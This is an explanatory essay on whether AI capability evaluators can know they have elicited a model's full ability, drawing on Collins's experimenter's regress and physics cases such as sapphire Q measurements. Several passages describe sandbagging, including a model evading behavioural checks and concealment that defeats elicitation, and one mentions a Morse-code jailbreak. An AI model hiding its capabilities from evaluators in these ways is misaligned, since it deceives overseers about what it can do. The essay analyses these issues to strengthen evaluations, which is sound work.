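# Can evaluators know when they have drawn out everything an AI model can do?

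## What capability elicitation is and why a failed attempt is ambiguous

Capability elicitation means getting an AI model to perform a task as well as it can. It is one part of a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can and cannot do, such as whether it can find security holes in software or guide a novice through growing a pathogen. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), developers and regulators use the results of these evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and companies that might adopt it use them to find out whether it could automate particular tasks.

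Evaluations need elicitation because the same model can do badly or well at the same task depending on how people set it up. When a model fails even after evaluators have tried hard to elicit an ability, the failure alone does not show whether the model lacks the ability or the evaluators did not elicit it well enough. Experimental scientists faced this problem long before language models, and the sociologist Harry Collins called it the experimenter's regress.

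### How elicitors raise a model's performance

Suppose a household wants to know whether a language model can total a year of shop receipts. The household gives the model the receipts and asks only for the sum, and the model returns a wrong figure. The household could then change the prompt to ask the model to go month by month, writing down each subtotal. It could also give the model a calculator, or run the same request twenty times and take the most common total. With more work, it could build a harness (also called a scaffold), which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, so that the model reads the receipts in one pass and checks its readings in the next. If the household had access to the model's internal parameters, it could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, here old receipts with their correct totals.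 Any of these might produce the right answer after the first request failed.

Professional elicitors use much the same methods. An elicitor is the person or team doing the elicitation, together with their methods and skill. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also lists having several copies of a model criticise or debate each other's answers. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. It also calls the work "part science, part craft" and warns that current methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to the next. An elicitor who did well on last year's model may therefore have to start again on this year's.

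Allowing more attempts can by itself change an evaluation's result. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try will solve it at least once in twelve tries about 72% of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had disclosed about their elicitation methods by November 2025. The number of attempts reported per task was twelve in some of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of GPT-5, ten to fifty in Google DeepMind's cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and five in an Anthropic virology test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported testing "helpful-only" variants, which are versions of a model not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The institute found no mention of any elicitation method from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A low score from one of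 these five is hard to interpret because an outsider cannot tell whether the developer tried to get a higher one.

### Why success and failure weigh differently

If the model totals the receipts correctly, and not just by luck, it can do the task. A wrong total has at least two explanations. The model may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the attempt did not bring it out. Under-elicitation means that the measured performance is below what the model could have shown.

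An elicitation attempt can fall short of a model's full ability for many reasons. The elicitor may have written a clumsy prompt, left out a tool or introduced a bug in the harness. Other causes lie in the model, and *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several. A model may keep an aversion to harmful tasks even after its developers have trained it to be helpful with everything. It may also imitate how a human would do the task when a less human way would work better. On one set of research-engineering problems, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, so an agent that had learned to copy the experts might well have scored worse.

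A model may also sandbag, or hide its capabilities during an evaluation. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, defines deception to include a model detecting an evaluation and under-performing. Unlike other causes of a failed attempt, such as a bad prompt, sandbagging may change in response to evaluators' checks for it.

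Mahran (2026) writes in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that it is widely accepted in the field that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability. A safety decision needs an upper bound. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields an upper bound, and breaks it into four steps. The developer first picks a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden backdoors a model inserts into company code each month, and builds a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one. The developer then elicits the model's best performance on the proxy and extrapolates from it to the original risk. If the elicitation falls short, the extrapolation starts from too low a number and the upper bound does not hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, states that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful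 capability.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), approaches the question of what it means to have an ability through the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. Kevin will get some vases wrong when the room is dim or he is distracted, so his performance drops even though his competence stays the same. Language models show the same gap, and it is often large. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, or changing how the software splits text into the units that the model reads, can raise a score without changing the model itself.

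This suggests a simple definition: a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some background conditions (a prompt, a sampling method, a set of tools). The word "reliably" excludes a program that emits words at random and occasionally produces a right answer. Harding and Sharadin think the definition is still too broad. Kevin, for example, may have memorised the labels of these particular vases. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer "What is 23 + 34?", but nobody would count that as addition.

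On their own account, a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. More precisely, there must be some set of background conditions in which, across many instances of the task, the model succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at that task.

Because this definition requires only that some conditions exist, one success is enough to prove that a model has a capability. Proving that the model lacks it would require testing all possible conditions, which is impossible because nobody can try every prompt.

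A person who tries to lift a box intends to lift it and can usually report having tried. Harding and Sharadin do not want to assume that models have intentions, so they propose defining trying by behaviour. A model's output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the elicitor changes something relevant to the task and stays the same when the change is irrelevant. For example, a model that is adding should give a new answer when 23 becomes 24 and the same answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Evaluators would then discard every response that fails this check and judge the model on the rest, so a refusal would count neither for nor against the ability.

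The substitute has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin point out themselves. For a task such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second half of the check cannot be applied. Behaviour also never fully determines which explanation of it is best, and people know much less about what goes on inside a model than they can safely assume about each other. A further puzzle concerns training a model to refuse harmful requests, which mostly makes it try less often without making it worse when it does try. If such training worked perfectly, no prompt could get the model to try. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet one would want to say that it had lost the ability.

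The behavioural check works worst on sandbagging. A model might answer every sum with the correct total plus one. Its answers change when the numbers change but not when only the wording changes, so by this check it is trying to add. An evaluator who applied the check mechanically would record that the model tried and failed. Noticing the pattern would lead the evaluator to conclude that the model can add correctly, but they must already suspect it has the ability in order to notice.

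Success after fine-tuning is also ambiguous, because the fine-tuning might have taught the model an ability it did not have, and there is no sharp line between drawing out an ability and teaching it. Harding and Sharadin treat the model before and after fine-tuning as two different models. They allow that if very little further training produces the ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it, and they suggest that the amount of training needed could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

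### The experimenter's regress

Collins arrived at his version of the problem by studying physicists who built lasers and physicists who looked for gravity waves. In his book *Changing Order*, from the mid-1980s, he treats experimenting as a skill that can never be spelled out in full. Usually the outcome shows whether someone has the skill, but it can't when nobody yet knows what the outcome should be. To learn whether detectable gravity waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look. But "we won't know if we have built a good detector", as Feiten quotes the book in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, until it has produced the correct outcome. The correct outcome depends on whether the waves are there, so physicists can't judge the detector this way without already knowing what they built it to find out.

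Repeating the experiment does not help, since the same doubt applies to the repetition. Collins concluded that when scientists in this position disagree about which experiments were competent, they are also disagreeing about whether the phenomenon exists, so settling either question settles the other.

With a model in place of the gravity waves, the circle runs as follows.

1. An evaluator wants to know whether a model can do a task, and for this needs a competent attempt at elicitation.
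2. A competent attempt is one that would bring out the ability if the model had it.
3. If results are the only sign of competence, the evaluator recognises such an attempt by the fact that it brings the ability out.
4. This attempt brought out nothing. Either it was incompetent or there was nothing to bring out, and to decide between these the evaluator needs to know whether the model can do the task, which was the question at step 1.

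The argument depends on the "if" condition in step 3, which Collins held is always satisfied. In his view, the proper working of the apparatus and the experimenter consists in their ability to help produce the proper outcome, and "other indicators cannot be found." This is a much stronger claim than saying that results are the most convenient indicator. If evaluators can find some other sign of a competent attempt, the condition fails and the reasoning is no longer circular.

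A positive result is also easier to confirm in elicitation than in the search for gravity waves. A blip on a detector may be a wave or noise, so physicists can dispute a positive result as easily as a negative one. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, anyone can run the code to check it. In elicitation, the regress therefore applies mainly to failures.

### How much a failure is worth

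A little probability theory shows what is missing. Let p be the prior probability of the capability, meaning the probability that an evaluator gives it before the test. Let d be the power of the attempt, the probability that the attempt would have revealed the capability if the model had it. A failure can come about in two ways. The model is capable and the attempt missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the model is incapable, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that a model is capable, given that it failed, is the share of the missed cases in the total:

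P(capable | failure) = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have some dangerous ability, so p = 0.3. An attempt that detects the ability in half of the capable models (d = 0.5) finds 150 and misses 150. The 700 incapable models also fail, so 150 of the 850 failures, or about 18%, are capable models. If d = 0.9, the attempt misses only 30, and the share falls to 30 in 730, or about 4%. If d = 0, a failure carries no information and the share stays at 30%. A failure multiplies the odds that a model is capable by 1 − d, so its value as evidence depends only on d.

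The formula assumes that an incapable model always fails, which is not quite true. Harding and Sharadin cite a study that found GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning. The assumption hardly affects how failures should be interpreted. If incapable models passed one time in ten by luck or memory, the figure for d = 0.9 would rise only from 4.1% to 4.5%. It matters more for successes. At the same rate, with d = 0.5, a pass would leave only a 68% probability that the ability was real.

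In these terms, the experimenter's regress means that evaluators have no estimate of d that is independent of the result. Suppose two evaluators see the same failed attempt. Neither knows whether the attempt was good (d = 0.9) or poor (d = 0.1), and both initially think these equally likely. They differ only in how likely they thought it was that the model was capable, which the sceptic put at 30% and the believer at 90%. Applying the same rule of probability to both unknowns at once gives the following.

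| After the failure | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model is capable | 18% | 82% |
| Probability that the attempt was good (50% before) | 43% | 17% |

The believer concludes that the attempt was probably bad, while the sceptic sees little reason to think so. Both have reasoned correctly, but they disagree about the attempt because they already disagreed about the model. Collins reported the same pattern among the physicists. More failures with the same doubtful method would not bring them to agreement quickly, because any defects in the method would affect every run. The believer and the sceptic would converge if they had independent evidence for a value of d, for instance from trying the method on password-locked models, whose real ability researchers know because they hid it themselves. Even then, that value would apply only to the method, kind of task and kind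 of model tested.

### What a user could get, and what the model might do unprompted

The power of an attempt also depends on what it is meant to reveal. People may want to know what a person could get the model to do, or what the model itself might do in conditions the test did not reproduce. Redwood Research calls work on the first question human-bounding elicitation and work on the second generalization-bounding elicitation. Both use prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning, but they require different evidence that the elicitation was good enough.

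For the question about human users, the elicitor stands in for an adversary and has only to be at least as good. Redwood Research gives the example of a test team of 100 full-time contractors, who outnumber the lone terrorists they represent and are probably more skilled. One can check that by comparing labour, skill and budget, without looking at the test result. The EU code takes a similar line. Its signatories undertake to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, and to match the tools and harnesses with which people will ordinarily use the model. (Signing is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among those who have done so.)

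The comparison is limited because it requires some way to rank people by their skill at elicitation, and it goes out of date as harnesses and fine-tuning methods improve. No test team can match everyone who will download a model whose parameters are public. The Singapore agenda mentions a system that was found, only after its release, to consistently give instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. A finding about the model alone can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin note that even if a model can't write malware, inexperienced programmers may be able to write it with the model's help.

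When the question is how the model itself will behave, evaluators have no human adversary to measure against. Something in real use might trigger behaviour that never appeared in testing, or the model might have been sandbagging. The usual remedy is to fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks, so that holding back lowers its reward, and then measure it on others. Redwood Research describes how this can fail. A developer has ten such tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. The task about colluding with other AI systems falls in the test half, and the model does poorly on it. If the model was sandbagging only on collusion, training never penalised that sandbagging, so the poor score is no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

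Mahran proves that if a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, it can answer exactly as a weaker model would, and no behavioural test can then tell the two apart. As long as the concealment survives elicitation, d is zero, however much effort the elicitor puts in.

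## How physicists learned to build a laser and to measure sapphire

Collins first studied experimental skill among builders of the TEA laser, where anyone could see who had it. The TEA (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. Earlier gas lasers had not worked above about half that pressure, because a current passed through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, and fails to energise the gas evenly. In 1968 a Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to form and sending them across the tube instead of along it. Others had assured its physicists that the principle could not work. The laboratory kept the laser secret for two years and announced it in early 1970.

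*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser. He interviewed their members and toured their workshops, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories where the technique came from. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days. Several people Collins spoke to had tried to build one from written sources alone, but none had succeeded. A physicist at Origin told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it.

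The laboratories that succeeded had all visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the particulars but had never built the laser. Rivalry partly explains this, since physicists would often answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing more. But the successful builders also did not know which details mattered. One of them had four contradictory theories of how his laser worked.

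One British group built what was, as far as they could see, an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but it did not work, and they gave up without being able to explain why. In another case, a laser's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, meaning how strongly it opposed changes in the current. Builders then thought this quite insignificant, and a physicist at Origin noticed it only because of his earlier experience. Decades later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave a slightly different example. Builders who had only a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the inductance of the long lead to the top electrode stopped the laser from working. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

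The written information could also overstate the precision needed. For one design, the source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

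These failures led no one to doubt that TEA lasers were possible. A working one could make the laboratory wall smoke, as Collins told Physics Today, so builders could easily recognise success. Everyone also knew that others had succeeded, so any failure had to be the result of a poor attempt. The experimenter's regress therefore never began, unlike in the dispute over gravity-wave detectors, which Collins studied next. Still, a single trial was weak evidence of a builder's skill. One physicist told Collins that the big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, so a visitor on a random day would usually have seen a competent team fail.

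### The quality factor of sapphire

Collins's later study concerns a measurement whose right answer was in doubt. The quality factor, or Q, of an object describes how slowly its vibrations die away after something sets it ringing. It equals 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in each cycle. For an object that vibrates f times a second, the time for the movement to shrink to half its size is

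t = Q × ln 2 / (πf)

The sapphire cylinders in this story rang at about 40,000 vibrations a second. At that frequency, a Q of 50 million gives a halving time of just under five minutes, and a Q of 400 million gives about 37 minutes. (Collins's article speaks of tens of years, which cannot be right at this frequency.)

The number mattered to the designers of gravitational-wave detectors, which bounce laser light off heavy mirrors to detect tiny changes in distance. Heat makes the mirrors vibrate. In a material with a high Q, most of that vibration stays close to the mirror's natural frequencies, where it does not mask the waves. According to Rowan's *Substrate mechanical loss studies* (2002), the design for Advanced LIGO, an upgrade of the American detectors, called for sapphire with a Q of 200 million.

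For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported Q values for sapphire of up to 400 million. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia tried to match them. Collins reported in his working paper *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000) that nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

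*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) sets out the reasons Western physicists had to believe the Moscow figure and to doubt it. The figure broke no law of physics, and Braginsky was well known for his theoretical work on detectors. But he had publicly disagreed with the eminent American experimentalist Robert Dicke over an earlier experiment, and few people in the West knew how to rank Russian laboratories. The crystals might also have been special. Moscow's early work on sapphire had to do with guiding cruise missiles, and the Russians let others think they might have crystals developed for the military.

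### Glasgow and Moscow

To measure Q, experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire around its middle and clamp the ends of the loop above it. They pump the air out of the chamber, set the cylinder ringing with an electric field, then switch the field off and use a laser to track the vibration of one end of the cylinder as it fades.

In the summer of 1998, after a series of failures, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon after, a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading, but within days of arriving in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were convinced that the Russian results were correct.

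Checkhov left them a piece of Russian sapphire that he said could reach 100 million. Over three weeks they tried twenty suspensions, each with several ringdowns at different air pressures, and never got above about 20 million. When they emailed Checkhov, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had told them. They had therefore learned little about their own technique, because a sample can test a technique only if the experimenters know how good the sample is.

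Collins remarks that people would take such a sequence almost as disproof if the subject were a paranormal effect. He pressed the leader of the Glasgow group, whom he calls Donald, to explain why he still believed Checkhov. Donald spoke of trust and character, but he also said that while they worked together, Checkhov would predict that some change would make the reading worse, and it did when they tried it. These predictions were evidence of competence that did not depend on the disputed result, because they came true before anyone in Glasgow had seen a high Q. They showed that Checkhov knew where energy was leaking away, though they could not show how high sapphire's Q would be once the leaks had stopped.

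Checkhov returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after about 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 100 million, the first measured that high outside Moscow. A sample of American-grown sapphire gave a similar result, which was evidence against the idea that only the Russian crystals were special. A Glasgow physicist who had worked with Checkhov then repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, and an Australian group also briefly reported replicating the result.

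Later figures were close to Moscow's highest value but below it. Rowan gives about 270 million for commercially grown sapphire. *Technology for the next gravitational wave detectors* (Mitrofanov, Chao and colleagues, 2015) puts the room-temperature record at 300 million, in a section by Mitrofanov, a physicist at Moscow State. The older Western readings had been several times too low.

The American detectors did not use sapphire, despite its high Q. Mitrofanov and colleagues explain that sapphire expands a good deal when it warms, which creates another source of noise in mirrors at room temperature. This effect is negligible in the lengthwise ringing that experimenters had used to measure a cylinder's Q. Advanced detectors used fused silica, a very pure glass, while the Japanese detector KAGRA uses sapphire and keeps it cold. A capability evaluation can go wrong in the same way, when evaluators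 measure a proxy task correctly but the proxy leaves out something important about the real task.

### Why errors push the reading down

Energy can leave a ringing crystal through friction against the thread, slippage in the clamp or collisions with leftover air, and each of these shortens the ringing. The losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(suspension) + 1/Q(air) + …

None of these terms can be negative unless something feeds energy into the crystal at its own frequency, which is very unlikely by accident at 40,000 vibrations a second. The measured Q is therefore at most the crystal's true Q. A timing fault could still produce a false high reading, and Collins notes that cheating would be easy. But honest mistakes nearly always make the reading too low, just as under-elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it is.

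The equation also shows how a wrong reading can be very stable. Suppose a crystal has a Q of 400 million, and all the other losses together would limit even a perfect crystal to 57 million. The measured Q is 50 million. If the experimenter swaps in a crystal with twice the Q, the reading rises only to 53 million. The experimenter is mostly measuring the suspension and will keep getting nearly the same answer until the suspension changes.

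Donald's group had made this mistake. When several runs in a morning kept giving the same Q, they had been "tempted to say that was the Q." Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed such a number. Donald said the main thing they learned from him was patience.

Measurements from the University of Western Australia show how small the important changes could be. Locke, Tobar and Ivanov, in *Properties of a monolithic sapphire parametric transducer*, hung one sapphire cylinder from wires of slightly different lengths, with and without a thin layer of grease where the wire touched the crystal. They measured these values of Q at room temperature:

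| Wire length | Clean crystal | Greased crystal |
|---|---|---|
| 35.5 mm | 10 million | 55 million |
| 36.5 mm | 20 million | 90 million |
| 37.5 mm | 100 million | 150 million |
| 38.0 mm | 29 million | 95 million |

A one-millimetre difference in the length of the wire changed the reading on the clean crystal fivefold. With tantalum wire, the best reading on the same cylinder was only 4 million. Locke and colleagues had an equation for the energy that escapes into the wire, which predicted that the reading would rise and fall regularly as the wire got longer. Their measurements agreed, which gave them a reason to trust their best length besides its having produced the highest reading.

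Because errors push the reading down, experimenters often keep the best reading and discard the rest. Iandolo, Amato and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanical Characterisation of Silicon for the ETpathfinder Test Masses*, measured silicon discs for a prototype detector by balancing each disc on a lens. They set up each disc about three times, measured each kind of vibration about five times per set-up, and kept the result from the set-up with the lowest loss. They decided how many set-ups they needed by how well the readings repeated, and the readings for each kind of vibration agreed to within 10%.

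Measurements could agree from one set-up to the next and still be wrong. Across the discs, some kinds of vibration showed roughly ten times the loss of the others. Iandolo and colleagues explain this with a computer model of the disc. Because silicon is stiffer in some directions than in others, the centre of the disc moves in certain vibrations and loses energy to the lens that supports it. This error affected every set-up alike, so balancing the disc again could not remove it.

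Keeping the best result is riskier in elicitation, because a model can pass some tests by luck. If a model guesses at random on 100 yes-or-no questions, it will average 50 right, but the best of twenty runs will typically score about 59. Choosing the best run is safe only where success is hard to produce by accident, as with a working attack on software.

### What passed between the laboratories

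Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on through contact and that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Collins divides it into five kinds and assigns several of the sapphire examples to more than one.

| Kind | What it means | In the sapphire work |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed knowledge | The experimenter keeps a trick back, or a journal has no room for it | Checkhov halved the pumping time by making exploratory runs in a poorer vacuum, a detail that papers tend to omit |
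| Mismatched salience | Teacher and learner pay attention to different details, so neither asks or tells | Glasgow used long suspensions, as in a full-size detector; Checkhov used very short ones, which are less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy |
| Ostensive knowledge | Someone can show it or point to it, but words do not convey it | How much grease to leave on the crystal, and how much care to take over the clamp |
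| Unrecognised knowledge | The experimenter does something that matters without realising that it does, and the learner copies it | Partly, the choice of thread and the ways of clamping and greasing it |
| Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge | People do it without knowing how, as when they speak their native language | None, because both groups already shared the general habits of physics |

The grease shows how little a written instruction may convey. In a book published in English in 1985, Braginsky's group had written that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. They did not specify how much to use, and the right amount is hard to put into words. Checkhov showed the Glasgow physicists two methods. In one, he greased a thick thread with lard, hung the crystal from it to leave a faint ring of grease, and then rehung the crystal on fine Chinese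 silk placed along that ring. In the other, he ran the silk across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some people had the right kind of skin, so they recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

Grease is only part of the explanation, although the Nature editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) tells the story as a search for the right lubricant. In its account, Western researchers succeed once they realise that the grease came from a Russian physicist's skin. Lard worked too, and in the measurements by Locke and colleagues grease improved the reading by a factor of between 1.5 and 5.5, depending on the length of the wire. A laboratory that learned only about the grease could therefore still have fallen well short.

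Some of the craft did become ordinary written procedure. In *Report to the April 25, 2003 Core Optics Downselect Committee Meeting*, Willems and Busby (2003) mention in a single sentence that they polished their suspension wires and greased them with lard. They measured a Q of at least 200 million in each of two 40-kilogram sapphires. By then, however, physicists at several laboratories knew that such values were possible and how much patience it took to measure them.

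Collins argues that trust matters more as a cause of successful repetition than as a result of it. Without trust in Checkhov, the Glasgow group would probably not have kept going through a year of low readings. Their determination to find a high Q was also fairly harmless, because the experiment could not easily produce one by mistake. If errors could have raised the reading as easily as they lowered it, a group that kept adjusting its apparatus until it got the number it expected might well have got it by chance. But trust gave them no way to know when to stop. If sapphire's true Q had been 50 million, the same trust would have kept them adjusting clamps in search of a higher value that did not exist.

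### Reporting how hard a result was

Someone who thinks people can learn to ride a bicycle in one minute will start to doubt that anyone can ride one after a few minutes of falling off. Collins uses this example to show that learners need to know how difficult a skill is. He proposes that scientific papers include a "second order measure" of skill, a term from his earlier work with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. It describes how hard a result was to get the first time and how hard it still is. In his invented example, the first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs. The same experimenters now need between 1 and 13 two-hour runs for each new sample, and typically about 7.

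Such figures would help readers judge how much weight to give a failure. Suppose every run has the same chance of success, one in 7 for the experienced group and one in 165 for a newcomer. If success is possible at all, the chance of at least one success in twenty runs, called the power of the attempt, is 95% for the experienced group and 11% for the newcomer. An observer who first thought the result 30% likely to be real should lower that to 2% after twenty failures by the experienced group, but only to 28% after twenty by the newcomer. In practice, the chance of success changes as people learn, and one hidden fault can spoil every run. The example still shows why the number of failed runs means little unless readers know roughly how many runs a success normally takes.

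A similar record for an elicitation attempt could contain:

- the starting score and every change the elicitors tried, in order, with the score after each, including changes that did nothing or made it worse
- the hours of work, the computing cost and the elicitors' experience with similar models
- when the last improvement came and why they stopped
- how reliably the final set-up gives the same score when they run it again
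- how many changes the same team has needed on comparable tasks where it eventually succeeded
- how close another team came using only the written instructions

Some developers already publish the number of tries a model gets at each task, but Collins's proposal is about how many set-ups people had to build. Twelve tries with one prompt and one harness, like twelve ringdowns on one suspension, show how much the results vary within a single set-up. The last item on the list would test directly for tacit knowledge, because a second team that falls far short has probably missed something that the instructions left out.

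Evaluators would still need judgement to interpret the record. A score that was still climbing when the money ran out suggests there was more to find, but a score that had levelled off may only show that the elicitors had run out of ideas. Glasgow's readings also levelled off every morning well below the right value. Researchers may also be reluctant to publish such a history, which Collins concedes would look like weakness under current conventions.

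### Measuring with no higher reading to aim at

The Glasgow physicists distrusted their low readings partly because someone else had reported a much higher one. Without the Moscow figure, the Western groups might well have concluded that the Q of sapphire was about 50 million. The evaluator of a new model usually has no such figure for comparison. An older model's score may provide a partial target, since a newer and generally stronger model doing worse on the same task suggests that the evaluator has not drawn out its full ability. But matching the old score does not show how much better the new model could do.

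*High quality factor measured in fused silica* reports the highest quality factor (Q) then observed in that material at room temperature. To find out whether the suspension was lowering the measured Q, the experimenters rebuilt it with an extra weight to isolate the sample better, and measured again. An evaluator can similarly replace the part of a harness that seems most likely to limit the model and check whether the score changes. If it doesn't, that part was probably not the main limit, though another part may be.

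Physicists can also calculate the minimum energy that even a perfect crystal loses as it vibrates. Mitrofanov and colleagues describe a sapphire cylinder whose measured losses closely matched this minimum at around 30 degrees above absolute zero, so a better suspension could have reduced them only slightly at that temperature. At other temperatures the losses exceeded the minimum, apparently because of the crystal's surface and its suspension. Evaluators have no comparable way to calculate the best a given model could do on a task.

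Physicists can also tell more clearly whether they have changed the thing they are measuring than evaluators can when they fine-tune a model. Greasing the thread leaves the crystal unchanged, but heating the crystal to remove its defects, as Locke and colleagues recommend for their sapphire, would raise the Q of the crystal itself.

Checkhov's way of earning trust, by contrast, does not require a known maximum. An elicitor who can predict which changes to a harness will raise or lower a model's score has shown some understanding of what limits the model. But such predictions cover only the limits that the elicitor knows about. They would not reveal one that nobody had thought to vary, such as the length of a lead in a laser, and they would mislead if the model was holding back.

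## The dispute over Joseph Weber's gravity-wave detectors

The Glasgow physicists who measured sapphire could aim for Moscow's figure, but physicists who looked for gravity waves in the early 1970s had only one positive report, and many of them doubted it. Gravity waves, also called gravitational waves, are tiny distortions of space that, according to Einstein's general theory of relativity, spread out from accelerating masses. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built the first detectors for them and announced in 1969 that he had found some.

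### Weber's bars and the six failures

Weber's detector was an aluminium cylinder weighing about a ton and a half. A passing wave would slightly squeeze and stretch the cylinder and leave it ringing, and crystals attached to it would turn the ringing into an electrical signal. Weber hung the cylinder from a wire in a vacuum and used stacked lead and rubber to keep out other vibrations. He could not eliminate the constant vibration of the metal caused by its own heat. This made the output jump often, and a gravity wave would appear only as another jump. Weber set a threshold and counted the moments when the output rose above it.

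As Koberlein explains, Weber used two bars about 1,000 km apart because heat would shake both at the same moment only by chance. To estimate how often this happened, he shifted one bar's record by some seconds and compared it with the other's. Gravity waves would cross 1,000 km in about three thousandths of a second, so any matches at a long delay had to be due to chance. An excess of matches at zero delay needed another explanation.

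One of Weber's graphs appears in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged* (1974), an exchange of letters between Weber and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM. The graph covers 20.8 days, for which Weber expected 414 accidental matches. Chance would make that number vary by about 20 either way. Weber was reporting roughly seven extra events a day, or about 145 over that period, which would stand out clearly.

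The physicist and historian Allan Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, puts Weber's rate at a thousand times what physicists expected from Einstein's theory. At that rate, the universe would soon burn itself up. But Weber's events also seemed to peak once every 24 hours, in step with the position of the centre of the galaxy. Franklin and Collins (2016) report that James Levine, who worked with Garwin, later said this pattern did most to persuade him and others to try the experiment. It should have made them suspicious, because the Earth does not absorb gravity waves and a source at the galaxy's centre would therefore have produced a peak every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

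Six other experiments found no gravity waves. Weber criticised all six, and his critics found fault with five. In his reply to Garwin, Weber pointed out that the IBM bar had a tenth of the mass of his own smallest working detector. He said that bar and another light one appeared to be the least sensitive of the nine detectors then running.

### Collins's argument

Nobody knew what a working gravity-wave detector should show, whereas builders of the TEA laser knew what a working laser could do to a wall. Theory made the rate Weber reported implausible, but the source might have been unusually close, or something might have focused the waves on the Earth. Feiten lists eight explanations Collins found for the detectors' disagreement and four for the excessive energy, not counting less orthodox ideas such as parapsychology. For example, if the critics' bars responded to a different frequency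 from Weber's, they could have failed to detect the waves because the waves came only at his frequency.

In *Changing Order*, Collins claims that only the proper outcome shows whether an apparatus and its user are working properly (proposition five). When scientists have no agreed outcome, he adds, they disagree about which experiments were competent (proposition seven). He argues that this is the same disagreement as the one over the phenomenon itself, and that settling it amounts to "discovering" that the phenomenon exists or that it does not (proposition eight).

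The disputes over the six experiments support proposition seven. But scientists may disagree about competence even when they have good evidence of it, so their disagreement does not prove proposition five, on which proposition eight depends. If physicists can find a fault in a detector without knowing whether gravity waves exist, they can settle at least part of the debate about competence without settling the debate about gravity waves.

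Collins's main evidence for proposition five came from asking physicists how they judged one another's work. They mentioned whether they had worked with a scientist before, and the scientist's intelligence, personality, nationality, contacts, record of past failures and way of presenting results. They also mentioned the size and prestige of the scientist's university, and whether the scientist worked in industry. One physicist admitted that "all this has very little to do with science". He said he would eventually have to examine the other man's experiment, and would find that he could not pick it apart as carefully as he would like.

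Collins concluded that no set of scientific criteria could establish whose findings were valid. Feiten objects that scientists might use unscientific criteria even where scientific ones exist. The physicist's remark fits Feiten's reading at least as well as Collins's, since he seems to have known what he wanted to examine but to have lacked the means to do it.

### Calibration and the surrogate signal

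Calibration lets experimenters judge a detector before anyone knows whether gravity waves are there. They put a pulse of known energy into the bar, for instance with an electric field at one end, and check whether it shows up in the output. Weber's critics did this and detected their pulses. They eventually persuaded Weber to calibrate his detector too, and the results suggested that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his.

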